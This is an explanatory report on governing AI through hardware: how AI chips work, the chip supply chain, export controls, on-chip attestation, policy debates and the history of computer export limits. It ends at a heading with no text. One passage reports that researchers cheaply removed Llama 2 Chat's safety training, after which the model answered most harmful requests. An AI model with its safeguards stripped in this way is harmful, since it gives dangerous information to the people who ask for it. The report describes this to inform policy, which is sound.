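# Compute and hardware governance: regulating AI through chips, robots and other machines

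## What AI hardware is and how it can be regulated

Compute and hardware governance is the attempt to shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the physical equipment that AI needs or acts through. Most of it so far concerns AI chips, the processors that do the calculations behind systems such as ChatGPT. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful ones to China. The same approach could extend to machines that AI controls or uses as sensors, such as robots, cameras, satellites and weapons. Advocates argue that hardware is easier to control than software, because anyone can copy a program in seconds, while somebody has to manufacture, ship and install each chip.

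### What an AI chip does

Nearly all current AI consists of neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by some of these numbers, adds up the results, passes the sums to the next layer of the network and repeats. Most of the multiplications within a layer don't depend on one another, so a machine with enough circuits can do them at once.

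An ordinary processor has a small number of powerful cores, which suits tasks where each step depends on the one before. An AI chip (or AI accelerator) has many simpler cores. The *2026 Annual Report* of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, puts the number in the tens of thousands. Nvidia's AI chips descend from the graphics processing units (GPUs) it developed for video games, which must calculate the colour of millions of pixels at the same time. A 2023 primer by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, quotes a Georgetown University estimate that the same AI work can cost tens to thousands of times more on older or general-purpose chips than on modern AI chips.

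"Compute" means the amount of calculation available or used, and people usually count it in operations (single additions or multiplications). To compare chips of different speeds, researchers often convert them to H100-equivalents, a unit named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chip specifications, but real speed also depends on memory, networking and software. The US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance.

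By January 2026, the world's stock of AI compute had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100 chips and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026).

### Why frontier models need so many chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, mentions 10²⁶ operations as an example of a training-compute threshold, the amount of computation in a training run above which legal duties apply. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. At that rate, one H100 would need nearly 1,600 years to reach the threshold, and 20,000 would need 29 days. In practice, chips spend a good part of a training run waiting for data or for each other, so the developer needs more chips or more time.

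Memory is the other constraint. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. Just storing the model takes thirteen chips, and training needs several times more space for intermediate results.

The chips also have to exchange data constantly. Typically, each group of chips uses a different batch of text to calculate how the parameters should change to improve the model's predictions. The groups then combine their corrections over the network, update the parameters and begin again, many thousands of times. One slow link can hold up the entire cluster, so AI data centres use specialised networking equipment, and Nvidia now sells many of its chips in racks of 72 closely linked GPUs. The company says customers can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs so that they function as a single computer.

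### Training a model and running it

Training sets a model's parameters. Inference, which means running the finished model, uses those parameters to answer a question or steer a machine without changing them. Fine-tuning comes between the two and is a shorter round of extra training that changes a model's style or teaches it a particular skill.

Training a model from scratch takes far more compute than running one copy of it. But a popular service runs many copies, and BlueDot Impact notes that serving millions of users can easily cost more than training. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's capacity grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and in 2025 the company split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than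 final training runs.

A rule about large training runs covers only a fraction of what AI companies do with their hardware, while a rule about the chips covers all of it, because the same chip can usually both train models and run them for users. An outside observer may still be able to tell from internet traffic which of the two a cluster is doing. Heim and colleagues point out that a cluster serving users needs constant internet traffic, whereas a training cluster typically reads data from on-site storage. A data-centre operator can see this difference without looking at its customers' data.

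### One chip's route from design to data centre

Nvidia designs its data-centre chips and writes the software that programmers use to control them, but it owns no chip factory. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia supplied about 65.5% of the compute shipped by the five largest designers of AI chips, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google supplied about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and China's Huawei 3%.

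Chip factories need machines that print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. EUV machines produce this light by vaporising falling droplets of tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026). American and Japanese firms are strong in other kinds of chipmaking equipment.

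The factory most often belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or firm that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), ahead of South Korea's Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. These figures cover all contract chipmaking, including cheap parts for televisions and laptops, so they are only a rough guide to who can make AI chips. Much of SMIC's recent growth came from such parts.

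An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked right beside the processor, so that the processor doesn't have to wait for data. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) ranks only three companies in this market. SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of it in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so market shares can shift quickly. The Chinese company CXMT has reached 10% of the wider market for working memory but is not in the high-bandwidth ranking.

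Packaging joins processor and memory on a common base. Nvidia names CoWoS, a packaging method owned by the Taiwanese firm TSMC, in the *Business* section of its annual filing, so TSMC holds a strong position here too. Older analyses did not treat packaging and assembly as a bottleneck, partly because China already did a fair share of the work. Demand for AI chips has since made advanced packaging scarce.

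The package then goes to a contract manufacturer, which builds it into a server or a full rack. Hon Hai, the Taiwanese company better known as Foxconn, claims about 40% of the world's AI rack assembly, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia supplier Hon Hai posts 40% sales jump on AI server demand*. The brokerage KGI (2026) estimates that Hon Hai and two other Taiwanese firms, Quanta and Wistron, assemble 80–90% of the racks that use Nvidia chips. KGI expects 65,000 to 70,000 of these racks in 2026, up from 25,000 in 2025.

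Chips are harder to track once Nvidia has sold them. Its direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, many of which resell the hardware, so the company that pays Nvidia is often not the one that will use the chip. Nvidia estimates in its *Segment Information* that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan ultimately came from buyers in the United States and Europe.

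Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But some major users, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. A customer in another country can also rent chips this way, without any chips crossing a border. Export lawyers call this remote access.

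The market shares measure different things (revenue, compute shipped, racks), so they are not exactly comparable, but the pattern is fairly clear. One company makes the indispensable printing machine, one foundry does most of the fabrication and three firms make the memory. Many more companies handle the chips between the server factory and the data centre. A regulator can therefore ask a few companies how many chips exist, but would have to do more work to find out where each one went.

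### Hardware that AI acts through

Chips are hardware that AI is made with. Another class of hardware gives a finished model something to perceive or act with, and it includes:

- robots, meaning machines with motors under a computer's control, among them drones and self-driving vehicles
- sensors such as cameras, microphones, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing pulses of laser light
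- satellites, which photograph the ground, relay messages and provide positioning signals
- weapons in which software helps to find, choose or steer towards a target

Nvidia sells carmakers both classes of hardware. It supplies a computer for the vehicle, with a recommended set of sensors, and the data-centre GPUs that train the driving software before it is installed. A limit on the GPUs would affect whether a carmaker can develop the software at all, as well as anything else it might use them for, while a rule about the car would govern what the finished software may do on the road.

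BlueDot Impact observes that governments regulate cars largely at the point of use, but for nuclear reactors and chemical agents they also restrict the ingredients. The case for restricting AI chips in the same way depends on how bad the worst uses of a model could be, and on whether anyone could stop those uses later.

The boundary is somewhat blurry. A robot usually carries a small AI chip to run its model, and some consumer products are powerful enough to count as AI chips. For example, in October 2023 the US government put the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, under the same licensing requirement as the H100.

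### The regulator's tools

Governments have eight main instruments for controlling hardware, most of them much older than AI.

- Under a registration rule, owners or sellers must tell the authorities what equipment they hold.
- An export licence is a permission that a seller needs before sending listed goods to certain countries or buyers.
- An import ban keeps foreign goods out of a country, often because the government distrusts their maker.
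- A product standard sets out what a device must do, or withstand, before anyone may sell it.
- A procurement ban stops public bodies, and sometimes their contractors, from buying a product that private customers may still buy.
- Inspection means that officials or independent examiners look at the hardware itself.
- An on-chip mechanism is a feature of a chip's circuits or built-in software that reports on or limits how or where someone uses the chip.
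- In a treaty, states accept common limits and may agree to let others check that they comply.

A single sale can involve several of these. In February 2026 the US government licensed Nvidia to export small numbers of its H200 chips to particular customers in China. Nvidia told its investors that the licence requires each shipment to be inspected in the United States first, and that bringing the chips into the country for inspection makes them subject to a 25% tariff. At the time, Nvidia had earned nothing under the licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in, since the Chinese government had been discouraging its companies from buying them.

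### Firmware, keys and attestation

On-chip mechanisms rely on basic ideas from computer security, including firmware, the low-level software that comes with a device. Firmware starts the device, sets its speed and controls access to its functions. The manufacturer can usually update it, so a chip may gain or lose features after it is sold. This is useful to a regulator, but also to an attacker who manages to install a version without the restrictions.

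Manufacturers use cryptographic keys to guard against such tampering. These keys are long numbers that come in pairs. The holder of the private key keeps it secret and uses it to produce digital signatures for data. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but forging one without the private key is infeasible. The manufacturer signs each version of the firmware with its private key and builds the public key into the chip. The chip checks the signature at start-up and does not run the firmware if the check fails.

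Attestation uses the same method in the other direction, to let a chip prove something to an outsider. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer places a unique private key inside each chip and keeps a record of the matching public key.
2. A person who wants to check a chip, the verifier, sends it a fresh random number.
3. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the firmware it is running and signs the fingerprint together with the random number.
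4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's record and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version.

The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. If all the checks succeed, the verifier knows that a genuine chip with a particular identity is running particular software, provided that nobody has extracted the private key. The owner has physical possession of the chip and can spend as long as needed trying to extract the key. Basic attestation also does not show where the chip is, or whether it is training a model or forecasting the weather.

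## Theory: why hardware might be easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes what is still the standard theoretical case for governing AI through hardware. The paper has nineteen authors, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. It describes an AI system as the product of data, algorithms (the methods and code that turn data into a model), compute, and the people who put these together. A government that wants to influence AI before anyone uses it has to act on one of these ingredients or on the trained model itself. The paper argues that compute is the easiest to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few firms can produce it.

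The idea predates the current chip controls. When Hwang (2018) wrote *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, many groups were drafting ethical principles for AI researchers and companies. Hwang expected these principles to become harder to enforce as more people gained access to the technology. He saw more promise in hardware, because its production is more centralised and easier to monitor than software or data. Possible tools included export controls, support for domestic chipmaking and technical standards. But Hwang warned that the advantage might be temporary, because researchers could find methods that need less compute, and worries about access to chips would give them a reason to look.

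### The four properties

Detectability means an outsider can find large-scale AI work. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. It needs a huge building, permits and a large power connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. A dataset or an algorithm, by contrast, can fit on a portable drive.

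Clusters are easier to detect than individual chips. A single chip is easy to carry and, unlike uranium, gives off no radiation that a port scanner could pick up. But a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the machines inside are doing, and most large data centres mainly contain general-purpose servers.

Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it by unplugging it or cancelling a customer's access. It is also what economists call rivalrous, meaning that while one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can. Published algorithms are neither, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Trained models are somewhere in between. A company can keep a model on its own servers and sell only the answers, but it can't recall the parameters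 after publishing them or losing them to a thief.

Quantifiability is partly a matter of counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and connection bandwidth. People also count the operations that went into training a particular model, and it's easy to confuse the two measurements. They are related by a simple upper bound:

operations in a training run ≤ number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

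An inspector who knows the size of a computing cluster can work out which models it could have trained in a given period. There is no comparable way to measure talent. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and differ between fields.

The last property, a supply chain that depends on a few firms such as ASML and TSMC, strengthens the others. A chip registry would need reports from only a few factories, and it would be extremely hard to build a secret factory that could make unregistered "ghost chips" close to the state of the art. Sastry and colleagues compare this concentration with the supply of dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states restrict nuclear exports. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

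The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties, while data, algorithms and talent get no more than "medium" on any. Trained models rate "high" for concentration, since only a few dozen organisations work at the frontier, but "low" for detectability and quantifiability. These ratings are informed judgements, not measurements.

Controlling hardware matters mainly because regulating the finished product, as governments mostly do with cars, may not be enough for the worst risks from AI. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons. First, one copy of a model runs on fairly little hardware, so a regulator can't reliably find every copy, especially after a theft. Second, the harm can spread without the model, as when somebody uses a model once to design a dangerous pathogen and the design then spreads.

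### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues group the possible policies under three headings.

Visibility means knowing who is building what. Cloud companies could report their largest customers, and a registry could track each chip from the factory to the data centre. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report large clusters and very large training runs, but the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. A central file of these reports would be useful to spies as well as regulators, because it would show how far along each company was.

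Allocation means influencing who gets compute. Export controls deny chips to some buyers, while public supercomputers give researchers computing time they couldn't otherwise afford. A far more drastic proposal is a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most new AI chips at market prices and release them at a pace they consider safe. In the proposal's example, the reserve might fill half of each order and hold back the rest for at least six months.

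Enforcement covers preventing and punishing violations. A cloud provider could cut off a developer that fails to submit a safety audit. Engineers might also design chips that can't be linked into very large clusters, that stop working when a licence expires, or that start a big job only after several parties have signed it. The last idea resembles the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person.

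Allocation and enforcement depend on visibility, since a regulator can't withhold chips from a developer it doesn't know about. The authors disagree about which of these policies would be desirable, and present many of them as sketches.

### The same test applied to other hardware

The table applies the four definitions to the other kinds of hardware that AI uses. Only the first row follows Sastry and colleagues. The rest are rough judgements based on general features of each category, and individual products will differ.

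| Hardware | Detectable? | Excludable? | Quantifiable? | Few makers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | High for clusters, which need large buildings and many megawatts; low for single chips | High: the owner or cloud provider can cut off a user | High: officials can count chips and compare their speeds | High: several steps have only one to three major suppliers |
| Robots | Low: many work indoors on ordinary power | Medium: a maker can refuse a sale, but buyers can build simple robots from common parts | Medium: units are countable, but no single number captures what a robot can do | Low: firms in many countries make them |
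| Sensors | Low: most are small, and every smartphone contains several | Low: shops sell cheap ones everywhere | Medium: range and resolution are measurable, but nobody knows the total in use | Medium: few firms make advanced image sensors, many make simpler types |
| Satellites | High: radar and telescopes can follow launches and orbits | Medium: states license launches, but operators can sell images and signals widely | High: public catalogues list objects in orbit, though their abilities are harder to judge | Medium: many organisations build satellites, fewer can launch them |
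| Weapons | Mixed: warships and missile silos are visible from space, small drones and software are not | Medium: states can block arms sales, but buyers may make their own | Mixed: inspectors can count missiles, but not degrees of autonomy | Medium: few states make advanced missiles, many can make armed drones |

Besides having the four properties, hardware must be something AI developers need and can't easily replace. Satellites have the four properties to nearly the same degree as AI chips, but controlling them would give a government very little influence over AI development, because developers don't need satellites to train large language models. Sastry and colleagues argue separately that developers do need compute. Since about 2010, the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled roughly every six months, and basic measures of model performance have improved fairly predictably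 with it.

Robots and sensors are more directly involved in AI development than satellites are, because they collect training data from the physical world. But computation may replace some of that data, since, as Hwang noted, developers can train a robot's software in simulation. A limit on robots or sensors might therefore increase the demand for chips. Such a limit makes more sense as a way to govern what finished AI systems do than as a way to govern their development.

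Inspectors may be able to count weapons and still miss the feature that worries them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements, which experts can check against objective standards. Nobody has an equivalent way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Sastry and colleagues add that an autonomous weapon can look and behave exactly like one under human control. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) judged broad bans on military AI unlikely to succeed, partly because compliance is hard to verify.

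### Can outsiders really detect AI training?

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, argues that AI cannot be usefully detected. Enriching uranium takes industrial plants and special materials, which inspectors can look for. In Koonin's view, AI has no equivalent, because a data centre for language models differs only in degree from one for advertising, and outsiders cannot tell the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips from a weather forecast.

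That is probably right about what outsiders can see, but the example is a fairly small model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is one sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order, so compute governance was never likely to catch such a run. For much larger runs, the data-centre operator knows how many chips each customer is using and for how long, and can often distinguish training from inference.

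Detection depends on the operator's cooperation or on access for inspectors. A government can demand either at home, but a rival state may refuse both. Even then, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is cautiously optimistic that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. States would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly if the political will appeared.

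### Is compute a good measure of risk?

A count of training operations is of little use to a safety regulator unless it is related to how dangerous a model is. The two are roughly related for general-purpose models, but may not be for specialised ones. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human could, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Twenty H100s running at their peak rate for 16-bit operations could do 10²³ operations in about two months. AlphaFold 2 is not a weapon, but a model for designing pathogens that took similarly little compute to train would be far below a threshold of 10²⁶. Biden's order dealt with this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

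Another problem is that people can cheaply modify a model after it is trained. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used one GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model Meta had released for download. The modified model answered most requests for harmful information.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defend it as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can verify it. A model above the threshold would then get a closer look, with its safeguards based on other measures. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers support well-designed compute thresholds, some would avoid them as poor proxies, and others would use them only with more direct measures of risk.

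Regulators could test what a model can do instead of relying on compute thresholds. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) prefers such tests for weapons risks and calls compute thresholds an unstable substitute, but concedes that tests have weaknesses too. Developers can train models to score well on them, and whoever runs the tests gains influence over what counts as dangerous. Testing also requires a model that already exists, so it comes too late to prevent the training.

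The proxy problem is more serious for training-compute thresholds than for rules about chips. An export control limits a buyer's total compute without requiring officials to judge any particular model. But it does no more than a threshold to stop a dangerous model that needs only twenty chips.

### Who gets the power to exclude?

Restricting access to compute requires someone to decide who gets it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that when a resource is this easy to meter and deny, states and companies control it by default and sharing becomes the exception. Sastry and colleagues also worry that an oppressive government could misuse a chip registry, hackers could take over a remote off switch, and large AI companies could lobby for rules that keep smaller competitors out.

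*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the mechanisms best able to verify and enforce rules also raise the most severe political objections. If so, better engineering won't be enough to make them acceptable. The paper also says that countries in the "Compute Desert" have few prospects of using compute policy to influence AI. They would have to live with decisions made by the countries that have the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests letting countries buy large numbers of advanced chips if they accept verified safety practices, but somebody would still have to decide who has complied.

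The main reply is that the rules can be narrow. Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer devices and small-scale computing, and would add judicial review, public reports and at least yearly checks of the thresholds. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. When they wrote, renting enough compute for 10²⁶ operations cost at least $100 million, more than individuals and university laboratories could afford. Annual reviews matter because that price is falling. If it fell 30% a year, the same run would cost about $12 million after six years, and the rule would cover many more organisations.

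A July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, defends a much stricter scheme. Under Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, both governments would know where all the AI chips were, and chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. The essay compares this to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Those rules cause a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but they haven't turned the country into a police state, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14.

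The comparison seems a reasonable estimate of the burden on industry, but it is less reassuring about power. A drug inspector can shut a pharmacy, whereas Plan A would eventually let either government stop the chips in registered data centres at any time. The essay acknowledges some drawbacks, including a ban on training new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It also acknowledges that a less idealistic government might adopt this ban without the measures meant to spread power more widely.

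### Can a general-purpose technology be kept in a few hands?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the aim of limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They call policies with this aim "non-proliferation" and don't think such policies can work for long, because the know-how is already public and governments can easily afford the training. As costs fall, they argue, regulators would have to watch more and smaller data centres, using increasingly draconian measures.

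Narayanan and Kapoor also think that successfully restricting who can develop AI would be harmful. If many products rely on the same few models, a single flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. Fewer developers would also mean fewer researchers with the deep access that safety work requires. They would rather invest in resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

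Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), calls chip export controls a "modest" intervention about which reasonable people can disagree. But it argues that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint, and proposes several layers of control, including limits on access to finished models.

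Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium, with reservations. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. Highly capable models also have more kinds of uses than enriched uranium, and there is no nuclear equivalent of releasing a model's parameters on the internet.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the danger lies in a fixed level of ability or at the frontier. Suppose a dangerous ability takes K operations to train today, the rules hold everyone except a few supervised companies to C operations, and better methods divide the requirement by g every year. Others can then train a model with the same ability after

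t = log(K/C) / log(g) years.

As an illustration, if K is a hundred times C, the delay is about four years when g is 3 and two years when g is 10. Theft or an open release could cut the delay to almost nothing, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize open-weight models so heavily.

Better training methods also help the companies with the most chips, so those companies should stay ahead for as long as extra compute keeps improving models. A government could therefore keep some control over the most capable systems even as it loses control of last year's. This would be of little help if last year's systems were already dangerous enough.

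Delay and resilience are compatible. Sastry and colleagues want developers to use the more powerful, governable compute to build defences before dangerous abilities spread. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. Their concern is more about politics than about AI, because they fear that governments will rely on the restriction and neglect the defences.

Koonin adds that restraint will be unpopular because AI is so useful. Oncologists and farmers have no stake in nuclear weapons, but they benefit when AI improves diagnoses and crop yields. This makes a general halt hard to sustain, though it doesn't rule out narrower limits. Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. States have still agreed to limit some rockets, aircraft and naval vessels.

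Using this form of control may also weaken it. A country that can't buy advanced chips has a strong reason to build its own supply chain. If it succeeds, the industry becomes less concentrated and later controls have less effect. Sastry and colleagues expect building such a supply chain to be very difficult but possible over time.

### What theory cannot settle

The argument depends on several quantities that it can't establish: how fast g is, how many chips reach buyers who aren't supposed to have them, and how long a determined state would need to replace its foreign suppliers. It also can't establish whether an on-chip mechanism would survive an owner who has years to attack it. Even with answers to these questions, people who trust their governments to different degrees could reasonably disagree about how much central control to accept.

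How much control would be enough is just as uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that nobody knows how much hardware proliferation would be too much, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. It still warns that governments could lose the option of restraint if they wait, because small countries are acquiring more chips and researchers are getting better at training one model across scattered sites. The Astral Codex Ten essay puts the largest successful distributed training run at about 0.1% of frontier scale.

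## History: earlier controls on computers, encryption chips and graphics cards

Governments and companies tried to control computing through hardware long before anyone proposed rules for AI chips. Western limits on computer exports lasted for decades and worked well during the Cold War. A US plan to build police access into encryption chips collapsed within about three years. Nvidia's first attempt to stop people from mining cryptocurrency on a gaming card lasted less than three weeks. These failures had different causes, only some of which apply to AI chips.

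### Export limits on computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, US controls covered nearly all computers sold to communist countries. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study funded by the US Commerce Department, found few cases in which a country of concern had secretly obtained and used a Western high-performance computer. The Soviet Union's own machines were well behind. Its fastest series-produced machine, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, could do 94 million floating-point operations a second, compared with 160 million for the American Cray-1, which was about a decade older.

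The Commerce Department first relaxed its controls on computers in January 1985, when it stopped controlling models such as the IBM PC-XT because factories all over the world were making personal computers by the million. The United States had agreed with Japan, its main competitor, in 1984 on controls for the fastest machines. At first the two governments kept a list of the ten or so most powerful computers. Some foreign buyers had to accept safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance or software that recorded what the computer was doing.

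India's weather bureau got a Cray supercomputer in 1986 on terms that kept other scientists from using it. Indian institutes responded by building their own supercomputers out of ordinary Western processors. By 1995 they had installed more than 30 Param machines, including some in Canada, France and Germany.

A list of named machines goes out of date with every new model. In 1990 CoCom adopted a general measure called composite theoretical performance, which is expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula multiplied each processor's speed by an adjustment for word length, the number of bits in the numbers it works on:

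theoretical performance = operations per second × (1/3 + word length / 96)

A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation counted as two thirds. Further rules combined the scores of the processors in one machine. Officials could calculate the scores from the hardware alone, without knowing what the buyer would run on it.

The United States and Japan set the threshold for supercomputers at 195 MTOPS in 1991. Some desktop workstations were soon fast enough to fall under the supercomputer rules. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee urged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it.

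Clinton did raise it, repeatedly. The table shows the main US limit for countries such as China and Russia.

| Date | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 (after a six-month wait) | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
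| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In *Export Controls* (2002), the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, put the total increase in the limit at nearly a thousandfold in eight years. On average, the limit doubled about every ten months, faster than individual chips were improving. Some of the increase was overdue, and some came from machines with more processors. The 2002 limit, for example, roughly matched a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, at about 5,900 MTOPS each.

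But the limits did not always follow the market. The Bush administration justified the 2002 increase by predicting that these 32-processor servers would be widely available early that year, and named ten companies that would make them. When the GAO contacted the companies, only Unisys was making them. The prediction had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not done its own formal study.

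### When does a computer become uncontrollable?

Goodman and colleagues argued that export controls on computers make sense only if an important military problem requires a powerful computer, a hostile country is capable of pursuing that problem, and officials and vendors can keep track of the computer.

The last condition depends on ordinary features of the computer and its market. A computer is hard to control if it is small, cheap, sold through dealers, or old enough to have a second-hand market. It is also hard to control if the owner can upgrade it without the vendor's help, since a customer could buy a small version below the limit and add processors later. Control also becomes harder as more machines are installed. Companies' estimates of how many they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The study assumed that a mid-range system became uncontrollable about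 two years after it first went on sale.

By this reasoning, computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in mid-1995, when the legal limit was still 1,500. The study projected that this threshold would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. It also surveyed military users about how much computing they needed. One group of research uses began at around 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational uses, such as detailed battlefield weather forecasts, began at around 10,000.

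In 1995 there was still room for a sensible limit, but not much. The computing needed for a given military problem stays the same or falls as software improves, while ordinary computers keep getting faster. Controls eventually stop working for every particular use, so the policy can last only if new and more demanding uses keep appearing.

In *Export Controls* (1998), the GAO objected that the Stanford study lacked evidence that these computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer found the controls still viable but much weaker than before. They had trouble finding uses that were vital to security, likely to interest a rival and still possible to obstruct.

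### A desktop computer above the limit

The 1996 rules left exporters to judge whether a buyer was military. In 1997 exporters shipped several high-performance computers without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China, according to *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Congress then required companies to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to about 50 countries. It also made the president wait six months before raising the 2,000 MTOPS threshold.

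Two years later, ordinary computers caught up with it. On 1 July 1999, the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) announced a new notification level of 6,500 MTOPS. Companies were about to sell single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS, and the administration now believed it could not control exports of any computer rated at 6,500 or less. Because of the waiting period, the higher level could not take effect until early 2000.

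Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, on 31 August 1999. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* gives the 450-megahertz model a rating of 2,775 MTOPS, which was 39% above the old level and less than half the new one. The law required special handling for the computer for about five months, although the government had declared it impossible to control.

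Apple turned this into an advertisement claiming that the US government had classified the G4 as a weapon, which it had not. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported that the rules had kept the machine out of China, Vietnam, Pakistan and many other countries. But as the White House described the rules, only sales to military buyers needed a licence. For a civilian buyer, the seller had to give notice and wait ten days for objections. That is manageable for a firm that sells a few dozen supercomputers a year, but for one that sells through shops it is probably not much better than a ban.

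*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that by 2004 most new desktop computers had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Japan had a similar experience with Sony's PlayStation 2, which needed a military export license because the trade ministry worried that someone could adapt its parts for weapons. Sony had already sold 1.4 million of the consoles in Japan when the Los Angeles Times reported the new requirement in April 2000, in *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. The ministry later reclassified the console as a general-purpose product and eased the procedure, according to Quang Hong of the games site Gamasutra.

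### Clusters and a new formula

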